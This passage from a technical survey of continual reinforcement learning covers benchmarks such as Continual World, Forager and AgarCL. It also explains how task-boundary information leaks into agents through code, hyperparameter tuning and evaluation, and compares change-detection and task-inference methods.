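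In CORA, the task information an agent receives depends on the method. CLEAR, which trains on a mixture of new and replayed experience, receives neither task identities nor task boundaries, while EWC and Progress & Compress use the boundaries. On Procgen, CLEAR had a forgetting score of 0.7 (lower is better), Progress & Compress 0.8 and EWC 2.5. On Atari, EWC scored 0.7, CLEAR 1.1 and Progress & Compress 4.4. CLEAR was therefore competitive without boundary information, but it also replayed past experience, so these scores do not isolate the effect of knowing the boundaries.

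### Whether the observation reveals the task

Withholding the task label does little harm if the agent can see which task it faces. An Atari screen shows which game is being played, so a single policy π(a | observation) can be right for all six games without a label or memory. The label may still help in training, because it allows a separate output layer for each game, which reduces interference between games. Without the label, a method that acts at each task boundary also has to detect the change itself, though a completely different screen makes this easy.

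In Continual World, by contrast, an observation is a list of 12 numbers that give the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects. The Continual World paper states that the agent currently cannot infer the task from this list. The task sequence includes "push" and "push-back", so similar positions may require movements in different directions. Without a task label, a memoryless agent would have to compromise between them.

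A low test score in such an environment does not necessarily mean that the agent has forgotten anything. Meinert and colleagues distinguish forgetting from cases where the agent still has the right policy but cannot tell when to use it. These cases should be rare in Atari, but they could account for much of the drop in performance in Continual World without task labels.

| Sequence | What the agent is told | Does one observation reveal the task? |
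|---|---|---|
| Continual World | boundaries and identities | no, according to its designers |
| COOM | boundaries and identities | largely, since the scenarios look different |
| CORA: Atari and Procgen | depends on the method | yes |
| CORA: MiniHack | depends on the method | with difficulty, since the tasks share their graphics |
| CORA: household chores | an image of the goal; the rest depends on the method | through the goal image |

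The task label also matters less when the tasks call for the same behaviour. In COOM's cross-domain sequences, an agent that mistook one set of textures for another would still be right to shoot the enemies. Hiding the label should hurt performance most when tasks look alike but need different actions.

An experimenter can check how much the observations reveal by training a classifier to predict the task, first from one observation and then from a short history of observations, actions and rewards. With ten equally common tasks, guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. If the classifier does much better than that from a single observation, a memoryless agent can infer much about which task it faces. If it succeeds only with a history, the agent needs memory, and the length of history required indicates how long the agent will be unsure of the task after a switch. If it fails even with a long history,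 either the task is hidden or the recorded behaviour did not expose the differences between tasks.

The six-by-six grid from the opening section shows how much the recorded behaviour matters. The agent's position gives no information about which goal is good, so accuracy from one observation is 50%. A history that includes a visit to either goal is enough to identify the good one. If the agent moves at random and so visits a goal in only 30% of the recorded histories, the best possible accuracy is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%. A trained agent reaches a goal in nearly every episode, so its history would soon show which goal is good.

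If each task's data comes from an agent trained on that task, the classifier can learn to recognise the agent's behaviour instead of the task. The experimenter should therefore record the same set of policies in every task. Each episode should go entirely into either the training data or the test data, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Repeating the test without rewards is also worthwhile if the agent will not receive them during evaluation.

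### Controlling how varied the tasks are

Pan and colleagues consider the design of the task sequence the main challenge in building a benchmark, because it involves the difficulty, order and number of tasks. A fixed set of ten or fifteen tasks cannot show whether a result depends on how varied the tasks are. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a grid environment called Banyan to study this. In each episode, the agent must make a goal object by combining or transforming other objects in the right order. The experimenter can separately vary the grid layout, the structure of the recipe and the objects it uses. The agent sees the whole grid and a description of the goal object, but not the recipe.

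A "task" in Banyan lasts one episode, and the larger change comes when the experimenter replaces the whole collection of tasks from which episodes are drawn. Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten such collections, one after another. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures per collection, the success rate at the end of training rose from about 0.69 on the first collection to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from 0.79 on the third collection to 0.81 on the tenth. Yet success on the first collection kept rising after training on it had ended, from 0.77 to 0.93. Each result comes from only three training runs, but the researchers found the same pattern with larger networks and in a physics-based environment.

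At high diversity, agents started each new collection at about the success rate they had reached on the previous one, so there was little lost performance for a boundary signal to help recover. One of the tested methods gave each collection its own output layer, so it needed a label identifying the current collection. Its success rate dropped to about 0.1 at every change before recovering, because each new output layer had to learn from scratch. Testing labels at only one level of diversity could therefore give a misleading picture of their value.

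### Worlds without imposed tasks

Anand and Precup tested their method in JellyBeanWorld, an unbounded grid that generates new ground as the agent explores. The agent sees only its surroundings. JellyBeanWorld has no tasks of its own, so they created tasks by reversing the rewards on a hidden schedule, without resetting the world.

In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report finding only two papers that had used JellyBeanWorld. They suggest it may be little used because it runs slowly and its memory use grows as the agent explores, so a better agent takes more memory to simulate. Their environment, Forager, is a grid whose edges wrap around, so the agent can walk in any direction forever. Its memory use stays constant, and it runs at up to 100,000 frames per second. The agent collects mushrooms, some valuable and some harmful, and the experimenter sets how far it can see.

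In one Forager experiment, mushrooms worth 30 points grow back slowly in one region, while mushrooms worth 1 point grow back quickly in another. An agent that sees far enough learns to harvest the 1-point mushrooms and cross over when the 30-point ones return. With a view seven cells wide, a DQN stayed almost entirely with the 1-point mushrooms, and with a view of three or five cells it wandered without looking for reward. The difficulty comes from the agent's limited view, since the rules of this world don't change over time.

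In another version of Forager, the agent's own behaviour causes the changes. Once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and a new one with a different colour and reward replaces it. Different agents therefore meet the same change at different times, and an agent that eats little may never meet it. Every 100 steps, a cue visible everywhere indicates which region currently has the best mushrooms. This version has no announced tasks, but the cue gives the agent useful information about what to do. The performance of all the learning agents Tang and colleagues tried levelled off early in runs of 10 million steps, well below that of hand-written search strategies with privileged knowledge of the current rewards.

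*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgarCL, an environment based on the online game Agar.io, in which change is more gradual. The agent controls a cell that grows by absorbing food pellets and smaller cells, and its reward is the change in its mass. Its speed is 100/mass^0.439, so a cell that grows from a mass of 25 to 1,000 slows to about a fifth of its speed. Its field of view also widens as it grows. This is active non-stationarity, since the agent's own growth changes the conditions it faces. When a larger cell absorbs the agent, the agent starts again with a mass of 25, but the rest of the arena continues unchanged and the larger cell keeps the mass it gained.

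Mohamed and colleagues trained three standard algorithms for 160 million frames in the full game, with ten runs of each, and none learned an effective policy. One needed more than seven days per run. An easier version had twice as many pellets, and they reappeared five times as often. In that version, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly, learned to play reasonably well. Three methods designed to preserve plasticity did no better than PPO alone. The study left out EWC and similar methods because they need task boundaries, which AgarCL does not have.

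The full game is a poor place to compare methods for now because they all fail. Smaller games within AgarCL are more informative. In the simplest version of a game with pellets along a square path, all three algorithms matched a human player when each episode ended with a reset. Without resets, none succeeded on the path, since an agent that strayed from it rarely found its way back. An experimenter who removes the boundary signal and the resets together could easily blame the missing signal for a failure that the missing resets caused.

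### Checking that the agent has to keep learning

One fixed policy may cope with every change in an environment, in which case the environment does not require continual learning. Tang and colleagues checked for this by freezing their agents. They used a version of Forager with two regions and two colours of mushroom, in which the rewards change every 250,000 steps on a schedule hidden from the agent. At first, the agent should collect purple mushrooms in the upper region, for 4 points each, and avoid the lower region, where every mushroom carries a penalty of at least 8 points. After the change, the upper region is harmful, and the agent should collect orange mushrooms in the lower region.

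When learning was stopped after 5 million steps, halfway through the run and after 20 reward periods, both DQN and PPO then did worse than the same algorithms with learning left on. The frozen agents could collect mushrooms effectively only in the region that had been good when learning stopped. This version of Forager therefore requires those agents to keep learning. Even with learning left on, however, both fell far short of a search strategy that knew the position and reward of every mushroom.

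Memory reduced the need to relearn. When Tang and colleagues gave DQN a running average of recent rewards as an extra input, it sometimes matched the informed search strategy. PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, performed best of the learning agents. Agents with memory also got worse when frozen, but by less than agents without it. The permanent–transient method, which had beaten DQN in JellyBeanWorld, did not significantly improve on DQN here.

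The result of the freezing test therefore depends on both the agent and the environment. In the six-by-six grid, freezing can ruin an agent without memory but barely affect one with it. Mohamed and colleagues found that the environment's settings matter just as much. In their easier version of AgarCL, PPO policies frozen at 32 million and 48 million steps played well at first but later collapsed. With four computer-controlled opponents instead of eight, freezing did not cause this collapse.

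To run the test, an experimenter copies the agent partway through training, freezes the copy's weights and lets the original go on learning. The frozen copy should keep its working memory. Otherwise, it could perform worse because it lost that memory, not because it stopped learning. The test also has to run long enough for the rewards to change. On Forager's schedule, a copy tested for only 250,000 steps might see just one set of rewards, possibly the one it had already learned.

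### A stricter protocol and the case for controlled sequences

In October 2026, Meinert and colleagues proposed a protocol with three conditions: the agent receives no task identities or boundary signals, it runs through one lifetime without resets that restore an earlier state or undo the effects of its actions, and it keeps learning throughout. The conditions apply to the complete learning system, so an agent would fail if its replay buffer sorted experience by task, even if its policy received no task information. Dividing a run into episodes for record-keeping is allowed if it gives the agent no information and resets nothing.

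Some existing tests meet all three conditions. Meinert and colleagues include Anand and Precup's JellyBeanWorld experiment and one in which simulated walking robots keep moving while their target speed changes. The robots start with recorded experience and know their reward function, which the protocol allows. Continual World and COOM do not meet all three conditions because they supply task boundaries and identities and reset the environment between episodes. CORA's runs with CLEAR do not provide the task information, but they still reset the environment between episodes.

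Meinert and colleagues identify a larger gap in what these tests measure. They list ten properties that a continual learner should have, including long-term memory, planning and knowledge transfer, and they found no evaluation that shows all the behavioural properties together in one agent under their protocol. They propose a survival game to cover more of these properties, but have not yet compared agents on it.

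Meinert and colleagues value task sequences in their own right for the controlled measurements described earlier, and point out that a low score in a rich, continuous world is hard to explain. AgarCL's designers, for example, had to build separate small games to find out why their agents failed. Mohamed and colleagues argue against task sequences because hand-made switches mainly represent abrupt changes from outside, while many real environments change gradually and in response to the agent.

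The controlled sequence is best suited to measuring how much boundary information helps, because it has a boundary to reveal or hide. Experimenters can use AgarCL to test whether a method works without a boundary signal, but it has no natural signal to give a second copy of the agent for comparison. Forager and JellyBeanWorld with scheduled reward changes are a useful compromise. The experimenter knows exactly when each switch happens and can reveal it to one copy and hide it from another, while the world continues without a reset. A method that does well there without the signal could then be tested in a world with no scheduled switches.

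### Task structure in a benchmark for language models

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems built on large language models improve with experience in six areas, including programming, database queries and poker. Some changes are hidden. The database's structure changes after 20 of 40 questions, and the poker opponent changes strategy several times over 120 hands. Other changes are visible in the prompt, which names the software repository or medical study the system is working on. Because the benchmark mixes task-agnostic and task-aware conditions, an average over all six areas does not measure how well a system handles hidden changes.

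Asawa and colleagues compare each system with a copy that starts every problem with no memory of earlier ones, much as the freezing test compares an agent with a copy that has stopped learning. The best system in their June 2026 results simply kept its full history available, and it achieved 25.4% of the improvement possible for it. They also use the change points to separate what a system carries over into new conditions from what it learns within them, but only in scoring, so the system gets no extra information.

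## Finding every place where boundary information enters

A paper can call its agent task-agnostic because the policy receives no task label, even though the training code empties the replay buffer at every task switch. To find out what boundary information an agent received, a reader has to check the learning method, the training code, the tuning and the tests for anything that would stop working without the boundary signal.

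### How to run the audit

Some components need the task boundary, some need the task identity, and some need both. A few also rely on the number of tasks or on how long each task lasts. The auditor can ignore divisions used only for record-keeping, as in the protocol of Meinert and colleagues.

The auditor first searches the code for every use of the task number. A trial run can then hold that number at 1 while the tasks keep changing. Some components will crash, but others will fail silently. An EWC agent that adds its penalty only after the number changes will train without the penalty, and a multi-head network will train its first output layer on every task. The auditor should therefore check what the code did at each task switch as well as the final score.

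Holding the number at 1 does not expose code that runs on a fixed schedule, such as a line that empties the buffer every million steps because the experimenter knows that tasks last that long. A second trial run can catch this by moving the environment's switches, say by 300,000 steps, and changing nothing else. Any action that still happens at the old times follows a hard-coded schedule, while actions that move with the switches follow the signal.

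### The learning method

EWC needs the boundary but not the identity. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it as a penalty on the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. While the network learns task B after task A, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

L_B(θ) is the ordinary loss on task B, and θᵢ is the current value of weight i. The anchor θ*ᵢ is the weight's value at the end of task A. Fᵢ, the weight's importance, is large if small changes to the weight would greatly change the network's output on task A. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and is unrelated to the decay factor λ in Anand and Precup's method.

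Suppose λ = 1 and training moves two weights by 0.5 each. A weight with an importance of 10 adds 0.5 × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25 to the loss, while one with an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.0125. The second weight can therefore change to fit the new task with almost no penalty.

The derivation already includes the boundary. Kirkpatrick and colleagues split the data into task A and task B, and treat what the network learned from task A as a prior belief about the weights when it learns task B. They approximate that belief with a bell curve centred on the anchor, with Fᵢ as its sharpness. Fᵢ matches the curvature of the loss only near a minimum, so it should be computed when training on task A has finished.

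In *Continual World*, for example, the code estimates each weight's importance at the end of a task from 2,560 samples in the replay buffer. It adds the result to the importances from earlier tasks and moves the anchor to the current weights. If the signal that a task has ended came late, the weights saved as the anchor would already have drifted towards the new task, and some of the samples would come from that task. If the signal came ten times by mistake during one task, the code would add roughly the same importances ten times and hold the weights about ten times as firmly as intended.

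PackNet depends on the task boundaries, the number of tasks, and the identity of each task. In the 20-task version of *Continual World*, when a task ends, PackNet keeps the 5% of weights that matter most for it, retrains them for 100,000 steps on data it has already collected, and then freezes them. The share is 5% because the network is divided among 20 tasks, which leaves no free weights for a 21st. PackNet also stores a mask for each task that records which weights belong to it, and uses the task's identity to select the mask at test time.

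A multi-head network uses the task's identity to choose an output layer whenever it acts or learns. During training, the agent can count boundary signals instead of using a task label if no task repeats. At test time, it needs the label unless it has another way to choose. Meinert and colleagues describe a method by Kessler and colleagues that chooses the output layer based on rewards received during evaluation. This method needs no label at test time, but during training it still uses known boundaries to create output layers and clear its replay data.

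An agent with a single output layer may still receive the task label as an input. *Continual World* includes such a variant, in which the network receives a list of zeros with a 1 in the current task's position. On the ten-task sequence, EWC's average forgetting rose from 0.03 with separate output layers to 0.14 with this input, and PackNet's forward transfer fell from 0.38 to 0.24. Both variants receive the same information, so the differences come from how the network uses the label.

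Methods that appear to use no task information can still depend on it in small ways. The benchmark's Perfect Memory baseline never empties its buffer, but it stores a task label with every sample. Another baseline, variational continual learning, normally keeps the weights close to a starting distribution. The designers found that it worked much better without that constraint during the first task, so their version needs a signal when the first task ends.

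### The training code

The training code in *Continual World* uses the boundary whatever the continual-learning method. The agent learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network, the actor, alongside a critic that estimates the value of actions. When a new task starts, the code does the following:

- It empties the replay buffer (Perfect Memory is the exception).
- It picks actions uniformly at random for 10,000 steps.
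- It waits for 1,000 steps before it updates the networks again.
- It clears the running averages of past gradients kept by the optimiser, Adam.
- It moves both the actor and the critic to a new output layer.

The rest of the weights carry over. Most of the continual-learning methods protect only the actor and let the critic forget earlier tasks. This works because the stream is divided into blocks, so the agent uses the critic only to train on the current task.

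These actions make sense when the new task differs from the old one. To see how much they can hurt performance, the designers trained agents on a task and then "switched" them to the same task. They measured forward transfer on a scale where 0 means learning no faster than from scratch and 1 means succeeding from the first step. An agent that simply continued with a task it had learned should score close to 1.

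| Setup | Average transfer from a task to itself |
|---|---|
| Standard protocol, separate output layers | 0.38 |
| Single output layer | 0.38 |
| Single output layer, buffer kept | 0.58 |
| Single output layer, no random exploration | 0.61 |

The designers conclude that buffer resets reduce this transfer the most. Their averages support a broader conclusion, since leaving out the random exploration helped slightly more than keeping the buffer. Which change helped more also depended on the task. For pushing an object, transfer rose from −0.03 to 0.64 with the buffer kept, but only to 0.35 without random exploration. For hammering, it rose from 0.26 to 0.56 with the buffer kept and to 0.74 without random exploration.

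Emptying the buffer and returning to random actions probably do their damage together. Once the buffer is empty, the only new data comes from random actions. Updates begin after 1,000 steps and run once per step, so the networks are updated about 9,000 times on this data before the agent acts on its own policy again. No setup in the comparison changed both at once, so their combined effect is unknown.

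A boundary signal can hurt an agent's performance if the code responds to it badly. An experimenter who hides the boundary by deleting all five of these responses might see transfer between similar tasks improve and wrongly conclude that the agent copes well without boundary information.

Emptying the buffer between dissimilar tasks removes samples that carry the old task's rewards. The buffer holds one million samples, which is also the length of a task, so if the code did not empty it, half the stored samples would still carry the old rewards halfway through the new task. Removing this step therefore means replacing it with something else, whereas the optimiser reset can be removed without a replacement.

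An audit can find boundary information in the code around a method even when the method itself uses none. Continual backpropagation, which keeps a network able to learn by reinitialising units that contribute little, needs no boundaries in its update rule. But as Meinert and colleagues point out, the image benchmarks used to test it reset the output layer or add output units at announced boundaries. In Caccia and colleagues' recurrent agent, the policy receives no task label, but the training code keeps separate buffers for the current and earlier tasks. The Atari agent of Kirkpatrick and colleagues infers task labels, then uses them to select buffers and game-specific parameters. Inferred labels are not external boundary information as long as the inference received none.

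### Settings that encode the schedule

Boundary information can also reach the agent through the experimenter's choice of settings. For example, Anand and Precup's method without a boundary signal consolidates on a timer. If the tasks switch at a fixed interval, a search over timer settings can find that interval, and the agent then consolidates at the boundaries without receiving a signal.

In the grid world, the rewards swap after every 50 episodes, up to episode 450. A timer set to 40 episodes coincides with only two of the nine swaps, after episodes 200 and 400, while a timer set to 50 coincides with all of them. Suppose a search selects 50 and a full reset of the transient part, and the permanent estimate for each goal has settled at 0, the average of the two tasks. The agent then starts every new task with an estimate of 0 for both goals. With a learning rate of 0.1, one reward of −1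 lowers the estimate for the bad goal to −0.1, and the agent switches to the other goal.

If the swaps move to episodes 25, 75, 125 and so on while the agent stays the same, the timer still goes off after episodes 50 and 100. These episodes now fall in the middle of a task, so the timer wipes out correct estimates. By the next swap, 25 rewards of +1 have raised the estimate for the current goal to 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. When that goal turns bad, the agent needs seven visits to bring the estimate below zero, as many as the single table needed in the opening section. The advantage on the original schedule therefore came entirely from the timer coinciding with the swaps.

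A search over real settings will rarely leak as much boundary information as this. Anand and Precup found that badly matched timers did little harm in this grid when the decay was gentle enough. The risk is greatest when the search includes both an interval equal to the task length and a strong reset.

Such a leak was possible in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024), which tuned the permanent–transient network in JellyBeanWorld, where the rewards swapped every 150,000 steps. The search covered decay intervals of 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 150,000 steps. All four divide evenly into 150,000, so a decay would fall at every swap whichever one the search picked. This means little at 1,000 steps, where only one decay in 150 falls at a swap, but at 150,000 steps every decay does.

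The same check applies to other settings measured in steps, including buffer size, the length of an exploration schedule and the window of a moving average. The simplest test is to keep the tuned settings and run the agent on a schedule with different task lengths. If performance falls sharply, the settings may depend on the old schedule, or the new one may be harder. Running a baseline on both schedules helps distinguish these explanations.

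### Tuning over a whole lifetime

Leakage through a timer is one case of a wider problem with how settings are chosen. Researchers usually try each combination of settings over the agent's entire run, then report results for the best combination on a run of the same kind. *Continual World*, for example, first chose SAC's settings, such as the learning rate, by training on all 20 tasks and averaging the success rate at the end of each task's training. It then chose each method's own settings by the final average success rate, which is also the headline score. The agent therefore starts task 1 with settings that suit both tasks 2 to 20 and a budget of exactly one million steps per task.

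Mesbahi and colleagues propose tuning an agent's settings on only a small percentage of its lifetime, then fixing them for the full run. They tested DQN on a version of Catch, a game in which a paddle catches falling objects, with a random pair of entries in the observation swapping places every 10,000 steps. Tuning used the first 1% of the 10-million-step run, or 100,000 steps, which covers about ten swaps. The agents did well early on, but their performance later collapsed under all three rules tested for choosing the best settings.

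The short tuning period favoured settings that made agents learn quickly at the start. In Catch, it led to a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.0001 when tuning covered the whole lifetime. In JellyBeanWorld, a DQN tuned on 20% of its lifetime also did better at first than one with standard settings but ended up worse. SAC was tested on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk for the first half of the run and then gallop at a higher target speed. When tuned only on the start of the walking task, the agent learned that task faster than with default settings but learned almost nothing after the switch.

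Hidden boundaries do not explain all of this. The same collapse occurred in a cart-pole task, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the rules never change. Full-lifetime tuning therefore also reveals which settings have long-run stability, which does not depend on task changes.

The tuning period can change which methods look good. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that all the algorithms tested succeeded equally when tuned over the whole lifetime. When tuning was limited to a fraction of the lifetime, recent continual-learning algorithms beat the standard ones. In the 2024 experiments, the permanent–transient network improved on plain DQN in JellyBeanWorld under restricted tuning, though a penalty that kept weights near their initial values helped most.

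Tuning only on an early part of the run does not stop a timer from encoding a regular schedule. In JellyBeanWorld, 20% of the lifetime is 300,000 steps, or two full reward periods, which is long enough for a hyperparameter search to favour an interval of 150,000 steps. To close both leaks, an experimenter should tune on an early part of the run and draw the task lengths at random, with separate draws for tuning and testing.

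### Scoring and testing

The agent's earlier access to task information needs checking, but a task cut that the experimenter uses only for scoring does not. Korte and colleagues write a result as a function of the stream of experience, the task cut, the learner's access to past experience and possibly to task information, and the agent itself. The agent also depends on the access it had earlier, so an agent trained with task labels is not task-agnostic even if the labels are removed for the final test.

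Some evaluations use the division into tasks to help the agent. Every 20,000 steps, *Continual World* tests the agent on all tasks, with ten episodes each, and selects the output layer for the task being tested. In the 20-task version, the agent learns hammering as task 1 and again as task 11. The measured success on task 1 does not rise during the second round of training, because the test uses the first output layer and training updates the eleventh.

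An auditor can check whether an agent uses a task label at test time by giving it the same observation and memory with two different labels. If the action probabilities differ, the agent uses the label. Test code can also give the agent boundary information without a label. If the code clears a recurrent network's memory whenever the task changes, the agent doesn't have to detect that its memory of recent rewards is out of date. Clearing the memory at every episode, or never, removes this help.

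Choosing which version of the agent to test can also leak boundary information. An experimenter who saves a copy just before each task switch and reports its score is using the boundary to test the agent at its best. An operator who did not know when the task would change could not choose copies this way.

### Components and their substitutes

The table lists the components to check. A substitute may perform worse than the original, and several change the method considerably.

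| Component | Information used | Boundary-free substitute |
|---|---|---|
| EWC's importances and anchor | boundary | regular updates with a moving average, or updates when the loss levels off |
| PackNet's shares and masks | boundary and number of tasks; identity at test | gates that select weights from the current input |
| Separate output layers | identity in training and at test | one output layer, with memory of recent rewards |
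| Task label as an input | identity | memory of recent observations, actions and rewards |
| Permanent–transient consolidation | boundary | timer with gradual decay |
| Emptying the replay buffer | boundary | smaller buffer, or more frequent sampling of recent experience |
| Separate buffers for each task | boundary or identity | one buffer without labels |
| Restarting random exploration | boundary | constant low rate of exploration |
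| Resetting the optimiser | boundary | no reset |
| Resetting weights or output layers | boundary | continual replacement of little-used units |
| Timers and other settings measured in steps | length of tasks | random task lengths, drawn separately for tuning and testing |
| Tuning over the whole lifetime | later tasks and their schedule | tuning on an early part of the run |
| Selecting an output layer or mask in a test | identity | selection from rewards during the test |
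| Scores for each task | boundary and identity, used only by the experimenter | none needed |

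## Replacing the boundary signal

An agent that receives no boundary signal can try to detect each change or infer the current task, or it can learn in a way that needs neither. Detection works best when changes are large, abrupt and far apart. Task inference can also replace the task label, but it needs more data than detection and can fail in more ways.

### Raising an alarm

A change detector tracks a quantity over time and raises an alarm when it moves far enough from its usual level. The quantity can be the agent's return, the error of a model that predicts the next state or reward, or a statistic of the observations. Each can miss some task changes. The return stays level if the agent happens to collect as much reward in the new task as in the old one. Observation statistics and the error of a model that predicts only the next state can miss a change that affects only the rewards.

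The cumulative-sum test, a standard detector, adds up evidence over many episodes so that a single bad one rarely triggers it. To detect a fall in return, it updates a running total S after every episode:

S ← max(0, S + (usual return − latest return) − allowance)

The test raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. The allowance is the shortfall that the test tolerates in each episode, and it pulls S back towards zero while nothing has changed.

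Suppose an agent's mean return falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the allowance is 0.3 and the threshold is 2.0. Ignoring noise, each episode after the change adds 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3 to S, so the alarm comes after seven episodes, when S reaches 2.1. That is 14% of a 50-episode task but 70% of a 10-episode one, which leaves only three episodes to use the information. A fall of less than 0.3 would never raise an alarm, because the allowance would cancel it.

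Noise makes false alarms possible. Suppose each episode either succeeds, for a return of 1, or fails, for a return of 0, and the change lowers the success rate from 80% to 20%. Each failure now adds 0.5 to S and each success subtracts 0.5. Treating S as a random walk that starts at zero gives these averages:

| Threshold | Delay after a change | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.5 episodes | 135 episodes |
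| 2.0 | 7.8 episodes | 2,265 episodes |
| 3.0 | 11.1 episodes | 36,395 episodes |

Raising the threshold by 1.0 adds about three episodes to the detection delay and makes false alarms at least 16 times rarer, which is worthwhile for long tasks. For 10-episode tasks, the delay takes up almost half of each task even at the lowest threshold, which would still raise three or four false alarms in 500 episodes with no task change.

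### What a wrong or late alarm does

The effect of a detection error depends on how the agent responds to a detected change. If it resets its weights, a false alarm erases learning that was still correct. If it adds a new output layer, a false alarm splits one task's experience between two layers, and the new one starts from scratch. If the detector misses a change, either agent continues as if it had no detector.

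A late alarm does the most harm to methods that store what they know at the end of a task. In the grid world, where the return falls from +1 to −1, the detector above would respond after two bad episodes. By then, with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the goal would have fallen from 1 to 0.62, and the agent would store that lower value. If the alarm came seven episodes late, the estimate would be −0.04 and would retain almost nothing about the old task.

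Backup copies of the policy limit this damage. In *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2024), the agent saves its current policy every 50 training iterations. When the detector signals a task change, the agent assumes that training on the new task has already altered the current policy, so it stores an earlier copy for the old task. This loses some recent learning, and the copy is unaffected by the new task only if the agent saved it before the change.

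### Why detection is harder in reinforcement learning

In many supervised streams, the correct answer arrives after every prediction. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of detectors that track the resulting error rate. A reinforcement-learning agent, however, observes the reward only for the action it took. Suppose goal A in the grid keeps its reward of +1 while goal B's reward rises from −1 to +2. An agent that always heads for A would see no change and miss the better goal indefinitely.

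Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study an extreme case in which a robot's joint weakens but the current task never uses it. The robot's observations have the same probability distribution as before, so no passive detector can find the fault, however long it runs. Because a later task may depend on that joint, their method makes a few test movements before the next task is known. It assumes that at most one mechanism has changed and that the designer has calibrated the test movements beforehand.

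Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, build such probing into a general method. DARLING wraps around an ordinary learning algorithm and works as follows:

- At regular intervals, the agent spends one episode choosing actions at random. It uses the results only to detect changes, never to train its policy.
- For every combination of state, action and step within the episode, it keeps a separate record of the rewards and next states.
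- It tests each record for a shift in the mean.
- If any test raises an alarm, the agent restarts the learning algorithm and empties all the records.

Probing can be slow. Suppose the agent has four actions, probes in one episode out of ten, and reaches a given cell at a given step in 10% of its probing episodes. It then tries a particular action there in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.25% of all episodes. If the test needs 20 samples, collecting them takes about 8,000 episodes. The guarantees for DARLING therefore assume that random actions reach every state often enough, and that changes are far enough apart to collect samples before and after each one.

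Its experiments broke these assumptions in almost all cases, but DARLING still earned more reward than every competitor in all the tests with abrupt changes. The runs lasted 50,000 episodes, with an average of up to 659 changes. One competitor, MASTER, also restarts when it detects a change. According to Gerogiannis and colleagues' analysis, its detector would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before it could raise an alarm, so in practice MASTER ran without a working detector. Evaluations of detection methods should therefore report both when the alarms came and when the changes occurred.

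An agent loses some reward even when its detector makes no mistakes. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) divides this loss into reward lost to forced exploration, before the alarm, and while relearning after the restart. In the cumulative-sum example, the agent loses 4.2 points by earning 0.2 instead of 0.8 in each of seven episodes. If it also probed in five of a task's 50 episodes and earned nothing in them, it would lose up to another 4 points. DARLING loses a lot of reward to relearning when old tasks return, because a restart discards everything the agent learned about them.

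The agent's own learning can also look like a change of task, because the agent visits different states and receives different rewards as its policy improves. Dick and colleagues therefore switch off detection for 50,000 steps after each detected change, or 100,000 in one environment. This prevents false alarms early in learning, but the agent cannot respond if the task changes again during the pause.

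A change detector can miss a real change if the agent learns quickly. In the cumulative-sum example, suppose the agent needs only five episodes to recover its return of 0.8. By then S has reached 1.5, and it then falls by 0.3 per episode without ever reaching the threshold. The missed alarm does no harm if the agent only needs to adapt, but an agent that relies on the alarm to store its old policy will not store it.

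Gradual drift has no boundary to detect. If the return falls by 0.01 per episode from 0.8, S stays at zero for 30 episodes because the shortfall is within the allowance, and the alarm comes in the 50th episode, when the return has fallen to 0.3. If the detector takes its "usual return" from a moving average, the average follows the drift and the alarm may never come.

Pathmanathan, Díaz-Rodríguez and Del Ser (2023), in *Using Curiosity for an Even Representation of Tasks*, used prediction error to find task boundaries. This did not work in a test where the length of a simulated pendulum changed slightly at every step, because the prediction error stayed high throughout and could not mark any particular moment. They also note that boundaries are harder to detect accurately when tasks are short.

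### Inferring the task

A detector indicates that something has changed, but an agent with several stored policies also needs to know which one to use. In *Task-Agnostic Online Reinforcement Learning with an Infinite Mixture of Gaussian Processes*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020) infer this from how the environment responds to the agent's actions. A Gaussian process is a model that uses stored examples to predict an outcome and estimate its uncertainty. Their agent keeps one such model for each kind of dynamics it has encountered, with no fixed limit on the number.

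After every step, the agent scores each existing model, and one potential new model, by multiplying the likelihood of the latest transition under that model by a prior weight that favours staying with the current model. The agent assigns the transition to the model with the highest score, updates that model and uses it to plan the next action. If a new model soon makes much the same predictions as an older one, the agent merges them.

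The prior weight of an existing model is the number of times it has followed the current model, plus 1 if it is the current model. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a new model has a fixed weight of 1.5. After 600 steps with one model, staying with it has a weight of about 600, so a new model is chosen only if it gives the latest transition a likelihood about 400 times higher. This protects against false alarms but can delay the response to a real change. Xu and colleagues observed delays and suspected that this part of the method caused them.

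They tested the agent in three environments that cycled through several kinds of dynamics, each lasting three episodes. The cart-pole task varied the pole's length and mass, Half-Cheetah varied the weight of the torso, and a driving task varied the route of another car. The table gives the reward in each environment, averaged over its kinds of dynamics.

| Environment | Mixture of Gaussian processes | Single Gaussian process | Single neural network, trained beforehand |
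|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 181.2 | 173.4 | 170.8 |
| Half-Cheetah | 35.1 | −9.3 | 14.7 |
| Driving | 56.0 | 45.7 | 30.8 |

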